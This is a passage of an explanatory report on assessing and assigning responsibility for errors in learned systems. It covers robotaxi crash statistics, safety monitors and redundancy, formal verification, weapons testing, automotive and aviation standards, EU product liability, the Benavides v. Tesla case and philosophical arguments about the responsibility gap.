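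Ignoring all earlier miles would be too strict, because most of a car's behaviour survives most updates. Zhao and colleagues suggest one way to need fewer new miles, which is to include what assessors already know about the car. In the simplest case, with no deaths in *n* miles, their method gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here *p* is the human death rate, ε is the developer's much lower target rate, and θ is the assessor's confidence before the road test that the car meets that target. The formula uses the worst case for anything the assessor has not stated. If the car misses its target, for example, the formula sets its death rate just above the human one, where a road test is least likely to expose it.

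If the target is one hundredth of the human death rate, an assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident that the car meets it needs 273 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent confident that the car is safer than human drivers. That initial confidence saves almost no testing, but an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident needs only 69 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also notes that high prior confidence can make the mileage feasible. The assessor then has to justify that confidence, perhaps by verifying a simple emergency-stop system or by pointing to similar products that proved safe, though driverless cars have few predecessors.

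*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence still counts after a change of season. In its example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that driving in summer is no more dangerous than in winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

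Developers can also limit the risk while they gather evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction of how long the cars will drive without a failure. A developer would start with few cars and add more as the prediction improves.

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

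The largest comparison comes from Waymo itself. On 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that its cars had prevented an estimated 841 injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles. The company's data page reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The crash counts in the first three rows of the table were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the others appear on its page.

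| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but makes no adjustment for serious injuries.

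Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to affect the estimated reduction, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 85 to 99 per cent. The count may also rise, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown if it cannot obtain the police report in time. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over this distance.

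The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes during those years, so the researchers read each account and counted only crashes for which they judged an ordinary driver would have called the police. They found 64, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower overall and 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries.

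The two studies give very different injury crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and weights its benchmark towards the areas its cars serve. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and use the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had a rate of 0.67 in San Francisco, which is 47 per cent below the lower benchmark even though it includes injuries too minor for the IIHS count. The choice of benchmark greatly changes the size of Waymo's advantage here, but does not remove it.

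Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The empty cars cannot explain why Waymo had fewer crashes or a lower rate of airbag deployments. The comparison may also be biased because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that average as a fair picture of how people actually drive, but stress that beating it does not make a car "safe". In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the finding applies only to driverless cars "on a limited scale".

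Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because every self-driving company relies on remote staff. Waymo answers that its remote workers give the car information in unusual situations. The crash counts cover the whole service, including those workers, so her objection casts doubt on how much the software contributes, but not on whether the service has fewer crashes. Her objection would matter more if the fleet grew faster than the remote staff.

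Waymo has about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as expected from human drivers, but they make up 48 per cent of its injury crashes, compared with 17 per cent of those expected from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven ones, though with only 13 such crashes the difference could be due to chance. Goodall had found higher rates for self-driving cars up to March 2020, so Waymo has probably improved since then.

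### One error in every car

A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still make a mistake that hardly any person would make. Suppose an update to Waymo's software introduced an error that occurred once in a million miles and injured somebody one time in 20. At 4 million miles a week, the cars would make the error four times a week and injure someone about once every five weeks. The rate of injury crashes would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82 to 81 per cent.

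All four errors might occur near schools, and the average would not show it. Koopman calls such concentrations of risk hot spots and argues that a good overall rate does not make them acceptable. Waymo knew of no collisions when it recalled its cars for passing school buses, so the behaviour added nothing to its crash rate. The comparison also does not reflect Waymo's freeway recalls, because it covers only surface streets.

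Shared software spreads an error through the whole fleet, as in the freeway incidents, but it also makes repairs easier because one successful update corrects every car. Developers need to count particular behaviours, such as violations per school bus encountered, to find errors that are not apparent from the crash rate.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a common safety design with three parts. A "doer" proposes an action, a "checker" accepts or rejects it, and a "fallback" takes over after a rejection, for instance by stopping the car. The checker may include a monitor that flags input unlike the training data.

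Even a perfect monitor of this kind misses errors on familiar input, which can make up most of the total. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the model gets 20 per cent of unfamiliar scenes wrong but only 0.1 per cent of familiar ones. In a million scenes, it makes 200 errors on unfamiliar scenes and 999 on familiar ones. The monitor flags all 1,000 unfamiliar scenes but catches only about a sixth of the errors, and 800 of its alarms are for scenes the model handled correctly. Real monitors also miss some unfamiliar input, as did the density models that assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to their training images.

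An alarm is useful only if the car can respond to it safely. Stopping works in a car park but can cause a collision on a freeway. Asking a person takes time, and the person may be wrong, as the remote worker in Austin was about the school bus.

### Several sensors or models

If a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if 5 per cent of the camera system's misses occur in conditions that also cause the lidar to fail, such as dense spray, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

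Cummings points out that lidar cannot measure the depth of water and has blind spots for long, very thin objects. Waymo's cars have hit poles and gates despite having lidar. The software can also make the same error with different sensors, if one trained network combines their data or if labellers overlooked the same objects in each sensor's data.

Adding a second model trained on the same data helps less than adding a different sensor. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment, two copies of an ImageNet classifier gave the same wrong answer on 55 per cent of the images that one of them got wrong, so comparing the two would not have revealed those mistakes.

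Engineers must also decide what the car should do when the two systems disagree. If either system can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for both systems' false alarms. If both must agree, the car brakes for fewer false alarms but misses every pedestrian that either system misses, which would be about 1 in 500 if their errors were independent.

### Hand-written limits on a learned planner

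A written rule can reject any path that brings the car closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance. Engineers can read and test such a rule, and sometimes prove it correct, which is why Zhao and colleagues see simple safety systems as a good source of prior confidence. However, the rule relies on a list of obstacles, and if a learned detector produces that list, the rule will not reject a path because of a person the detector missed. Checking the planned path against raw radar or lidar returns reduces the dependence on the detector but causes more false alarms.

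Engineers also write rules for the errors they expect the planner to make. Zhao and colleagues note that when the learned part changes, so do the failures that the safety system has to catch. For example, a planner might produce 100 dangerous paths a month, of which a distance rule blocks 99. After retraining, it might produce only 50, but 5 of these lead into closed lanes, which the rule does not cover. If the rule blocks 99 per cent of the other 45, about 5.5 dangerous paths a month get through instead of 1, so the car is more dangerous even though its planner makes fewer errors.

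### A narrower operating domain

A company can limit where and when a system operates without knowing what causes its errors, as with Waymo's freeway bans. The car can use a map to stay off freeways, but enforcing other limits depends on its perception. A rule against driving in thick fog fails if the software does not recognise the fog, or recognises it only after the car has entered it.

Good results in a narrow domain are also weak evidence of how a system will perform just outside it. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. Human champions easily beat the drone once the track changed a little. A developer that extends its service to a new city or allows driving in snow therefore needs new evidence.

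### Formal verification of small networks

Testing samples some inputs, whereas formal verification proves a statement about every input in a defined range. The toy car from the perceptron example brakes if 3*r* − 2*b* is above zero, where *r* is the strength of the radar echo and *b* is the brightness. For the parked car, with *r* = 2 and *b* = 1, the score is 4. If each measurement may be wrong by up to δ, the lowest possible score is

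3(2 − δ) − 2(1 + δ) = 4 − 5δ

This stays above zero as long as δ is below 0.8, so the car will brake for the parked car despite any measurement error smaller than that, and no test is needed to confirm it.

Deep networks are harder to verify because many of their units pass on a positive value but replace a negative one with zero. Each such unit has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Software can rule out many combinations or calculate bounds that cover them all. But the bounds usually become looser with each layer, until they are too loose to prove anything useful.

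A proof also covers only the statement that engineers choose to prove. The proof for the parked car does not stop the toy car from braking for a drain cover, because it concerns a different range of inputs. Engineers can state precisely that small changes to one photograph must not change the answer, but they cannot define every possible image of a pedestrian. Verification therefore suits small networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as distance and speed. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, despite intense research, nobody could yet prove that the learned core of a self-driving car was designed correctly.

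### Testing weapons

Weapons developers run far fewer trials than Waymo drives miles. Ukraine's defence ministry gave each of its seven drone designs three attempts. At 95 per cent confidence, a design that succeeds in all three could still fail up to 63 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds in two of the three could fail up to 86 per cent of the time. Such a test can quickly weed out very poor designs, which may be what a country at war needs most, but a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

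An opponent can also make a good test result obsolete. A recognition model might fail on only 1 per cent of the vehicles in a test, those with unusual camouflage. If the enemy discovers this, it can put the same camouflage on all its vehicles. The failure rate in use would then be close to 100 per cent, even though the test was accurate for the vehicles it included. Road users are also unpredictable, but they rarely search for a car's weaknesses.

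Military secrecy also keeps developers from learning from each other's failures. Cummings contrasts this with commercial aviation, where shared accident reports were key to solving the problems that came with automation in the 1990s. She believes self-driving car companies do not share their best practices either, but they must at least report crashes to NHTSA.

### Test ranges and simulation

Cummings wants governments to invest in physical test ranges for military AI. Her main reason is that the two most common types of self-driving crash in her analysis emerged only on public roads. She argues that simulation alone cannot make a system built from data ready for use. Weapons also act too fast for people to supervise them closely, which makes testing before use more important.

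Simulation allows far more trials than physical testing. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million miles and simulated more than 10 billion. A test range that ran 20 realistic trials a day on 250 days a year would complete 5,000 in a year. If all of them succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 1,700, and retraining the model would make that bound less reliable. But a mistake in the simulator, such as unrealistic glare, can affect every simulated trial, however many are run. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they could not reveal an error in sensing.

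Cummings's evidence supports physical testing in general more than it supports test ranges. The surprises she describes came from public streets, where nobody had arranged the scene. On a range, people choose the targets, the weather and the decoys, so they may leave out the same things that the simulator's designers left out. A range may be most useful for checking the simulator. Engineers could run several hundred trials on the range, with real smoke, damaged vehicles and a team paid to deceive the system, and then repeat them in the simulator. If the results differed, they would know not to rely on the simulator for those conditions. Ranges are expensive, and Cummings suggests that countries and companies share the cost.

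On paper, US policy already requires realistic testing. The January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for tests against opponents who adapt. It also calls for new tests after software changes to check that critical safety features still work. But it sets no minimum number of trials or maximum error rate.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of major weapons to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. Cummings writes that the US government has also significantly reduced its workforce for testing AI. She wants the UN, NATO and interested countries to make up for this together by replacing today's vague guidelines with specific test protocols and access to real test sites.

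## Who answers for an error that nobody programmed?

A manufacturer can be liable for a learned error even if nobody finds its cause. Engineers and lawmakers wrote most safety standards and liability rules for products whose behaviour people had specified, so the rules fit learned components badly. Standards committees now ask developers for evidence about hazards, data and performance, while courts look at the choices of the people who designed and sold the product. This approach works better for cars than for weapons, because people harmed in war can rarely sue anyone.

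### Requirements, code and tests

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, engineers list the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause. They rate each event by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent harm. The ratings run from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The engineers then write a safety goal for each event, derive software requirements from it, and link every requirement to a part of the design, to code and to tests.

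DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to be able to trace each requirement to its code and each piece of code to its requirement. They must remove or justify any code that has no requirement, because it could do something nobody wanted. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests execute.

The toy car from the perceptron example passes such checks with two tests, one with the parked car and one with the wet patch. Together they run every line of its program and produce both outcomes of the decision. The car responds correctly each time, but it still brakes for the drain cover. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100 per cent coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

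Engineers can link the requirement "brake for vehicles" to a file of weights, but not to any particular weight in the file. Slides from the committee writing SAE International and EUROCAE's aviation standard for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe this as the gap in current certification. People can trace source code to functional requirements, but a machine produces the detailed design of a model.

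The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists 34 techniques for developing individual software units, and Salay and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of them do not apply to learned components. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a neural network. Other techniques still work, such as fault injection, in which engineers break connections or change weights at random and then check whether the rest of the system tolerates the faults.

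ISO 26262 defines a hazard as harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition, because drivers may stop watching the road when a car seems to drive itself well. They can then crash even though nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that exist even when every part works as built. They include foreseeable misuse and functional insufficiencies, the category in which Koopman placed the Cruise crash. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

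| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles them safely | Engineers must reduce the risk |
| Unknown | Harmless, but nobody has checked | Engineers must search for them |

Engineers look for conditions that trigger bad behaviour, such as low sun or a cyclist in a long cape. They then improve the system or restrict its operating domain until the remaining risk is acceptable by a criterion they set in advance. If the criterion allowed one dangerous braking manoeuvre in 100,000 kilometres, they would need about 300,000 kilometres of driving without one, by the statistical rule of three, to show that the system met it.

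ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both car standards to artificial intelligence. Developers set safety requirements for the model and its data, look for weaknesses, combine the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the system after release. For a cyclist detector, a data requirement might specify the clothing, distances and lighting that the training images must cover. If the detector later misses a cyclist in a cape, an auditor can check whether the requirement included capes.

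Such an auditor traces the error to data and human decisions rather than to a calculation. However, neither standard sets a single error rate that every model must meet. The developer chooses the criterion and has to defend it, so a well-documented model can still perform poorly.

### The aviation standard for machine learning

European aviation regulators call their approach "learning assurance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must document everything from the raw data to the installed model, so that auditors can reconstruct how each version was made. Developers must also show that the model performs well on independent data and behaves the same after engineers transfer it to the aircraft's computer. The European guidance focuses on supervised learning and does not yet fully cover unsupervised or reinforcement learning.

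The joint international standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Documents with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

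The first edition will cover only models that are trained with supervised learning and finish learning before they enter service. It will also exclude software at the two most critical levels, A and B, where a failure could destroy an aircraft or seriously injure people on board. Driverless taxis already use learned models for functions whose failure can kill people.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with a modest case, a small neural network that Collins Aerospace used to recommend cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA agreed with the company on the evidence needed to certify the network.

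The FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses more on how developers build a model than on the finished model. It wants developers to state measurable properties of the model, including its expected error and the effect of small changes in the input. The FAA also uses "unintended behavior" to mean a model's output when the input is outside the model's operating domain. By that definition, a wrong answer inside the domain counts as intended behaviour, and the developer has to show that such answers are rare enough.

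### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by software updates under their control. The rules cover products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

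The injured person, the claimant, must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in five situations:

1. If the manufacturer does not disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes a defect.
2. If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court presumes a defect.
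3. If an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, the court presumes a defect.
4. If the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes the causal link.
5. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The last presumption matters most for learned errors. Shoosmiths' *The new EU Product Liability Directive* stresses that the claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is "likely". According to DataGuidance, a court can accept that proof is excessively difficult without the claimant having to explain the AI system's specific characteristics. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

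Suppose the cyclist in the rain cape sued the manufacturer. Her lawyers could ask the court to order the company to release the recording and the model's outputs. If these showed that the detector had registered her but with low confidence, the lawyers would have good grounds to argue that a defect was likely. They would not have to identify the training images that caused the error or retrain the model.

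According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU's highest court ruled in 2015 that every pacemaker or implanted defibrillator in a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective, without proof that the particular patient's device was faulty. This reasoning suits learned models well because every car with the same software has the same weights.

It is hard to decide how safe a product has to be. The directive refers to the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A self-driving fleet might injure far fewer cyclists than human drivers do and still regularly fail to detect cyclists in capes. A court might find a defect if it looked only at this situation, but not if it compared overall injury rates.

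Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence. The defence would be difficult to use for familiar weaknesses, such as poor performance in the dark or gaps in the training data, but it might succeed for an error that no known test would have revealed.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, near Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

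*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, giving only a visual alert. At 62 mph, the car covers 46 metres in that time.

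Nobody established why the car did not brake. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disagreed about whether this had disabled the emergency brakes. Tesla argued that it had designed the brakes to prevent collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a parked one. Cummings, who testified for the victims, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes or they had failed on their own. The victims' side blamed the "opaque" relationship between the systems.

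The plaintiffs could still sue over the design, because their experts identified choices that Tesla had made. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Autopilot had also locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, but he could get it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. The judge found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether such choices had substantially contributed to the crash.

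The victims had also claimed a manufacturing defect, which in Florida means an error in making a particular product. They suggested that mistakes in developing AI might count, since experts had not settled how to classify them. The judge rejected the claim because nothing indicated that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a wrong weight that the developer copies into every car, so claimants would have to treat it as a design defect.

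In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The company had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The result depended partly on who was suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that in most states a driver with McGee's share of the fault would have collected nothing.

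The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending.

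In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla make a serious argument that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane would also brake more often for phantom ones. They add that the features the victims wanted were not standard in 2019, the year Florida law uses to judge this car. Their case against restricting Autopilot to suitable roads is weaker. The victims pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already had such a restriction and that the NTSB had recommended one to Tesla in 2017.

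According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims did not exist. Under the EU directive, if a company failed to disclose such data when a court ordered it to, the court would presume a defect on that basis alone.

A Florida case would be harder if a driverless taxi, inside its operating domain, hit a cyclist it had failed to detect, because there would be no inattentive driver and perhaps no obvious design choice to criticise. One of the state's two tests for a design defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The victim's experts might retrain the model so that it detects the cyclist, but the company could reply that the new model misses somebody else.

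### Pentagon rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to people at each stage of a weapon's life. Developers must design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement does not mean that a person has to approve every attack, and the directive does not define "appropriate".

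Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend ships and bases. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

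The directive also applies the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". This requires staff to have an adequate understanding of the technology, and developers to use methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. A developer with complete records of its training data and tests could meet the requirement without being able to explain any of the system's outputs. The principle also doesn't give outsiders a right to see those records.

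Victims of military errors have little chance of obtaining damages in court. US law bars damages claims against the government over the military's combat activities in wartime. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court applied this rule to the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, which killed 290 people. The court dismissed claims against the government and against the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air defence system. The military can offer payments to victims but is not required to.

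### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019, they adopted a principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines, but the principle does not specify which humans are responsible.

On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to begin work on international rules, but they have not decided whether these rules will be binding. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and the United States and Russia have long opposed a binding treaty. For now, states have to apply the existing law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians but has no special rule for a model that mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

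### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that for certain machines no rule could identify a responsible person fairly. Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the problem in *The Responsibility Gap*. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that it derived from experience, which neither its maker nor its operator laid down.
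3. In new situations, neither of them can predict or control its behaviour well enough.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. Some of his examples, such as a lift that adapts to its passengers, keep learning in use. The second and third steps are weaker for a model with frozen weights, because its maker can test the exact version it plans to sell and decide not to release it.

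Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots*:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned users of the weapon's limits or if its choices no longer follow from their work.
3. The commander cannot, because the order to use the weapon does not determine whom it attacks.
4. The machine cannot, because it is impossible to punish something that cannot suffer.
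5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so using such weapons is wrong.

Critics mostly attack the third step. Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders do control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. Suppose tests show that a drone's model mistakes 2 in 100 civilian vehicles for military ones, and a commander sends such drones to an area where they will examine 500 civilian vehicles. The commander should expect about ten mistakes and is responsible for them even without knowing which vehicles will be affected, just as artillery officers are responsible for firing into a town without knowing where each shell will land.

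This reply works only if the commander has good reason to trust the error rate. If commanders were given a weapon as overconfident as the Air Force's experimental targeting program, and shown only its results from perfect conditions, the officials who approved it without more realistic tests would bear much of the responsibility. But an error can surprise even people who tested the weapon thoroughly and used it carefully. They took a reasonable risk, and it is hard to say that any of them deserves blame for the death.

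Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that a weapon can cause a death for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this makes such weapons wrong. They think the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. If it exposes civilians to less danger than the alternatives, they see no reason to forbid it merely because nobody is to blame for a particular death. Sparrow's first step rules out permitting such a weapon, so the disagreement is partly about what justice in war requires.

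Another answer is to assign responsibility by rule, without looking for the cause. The EU directive does this for compensation, and navies do something similar when they hold a captain accountable for a collision that happened while the captain was asleep. A state could promise to compensate every civilian its autonomous weapons harm by mistake, and name in advance the officer who must answer for each mission.

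Such rules can settle who pays and who loses a command, but they are less suited to punishment. Criminal law usually requires intent, recklessness or negligence, and a rule that ignored these could punish somebody who had done nothing wrong. John Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that people will still look for someone who deserves punishment, and may not find anyone. They may instead blame the person closest to the machine. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors did not charge Uber but did charge the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.
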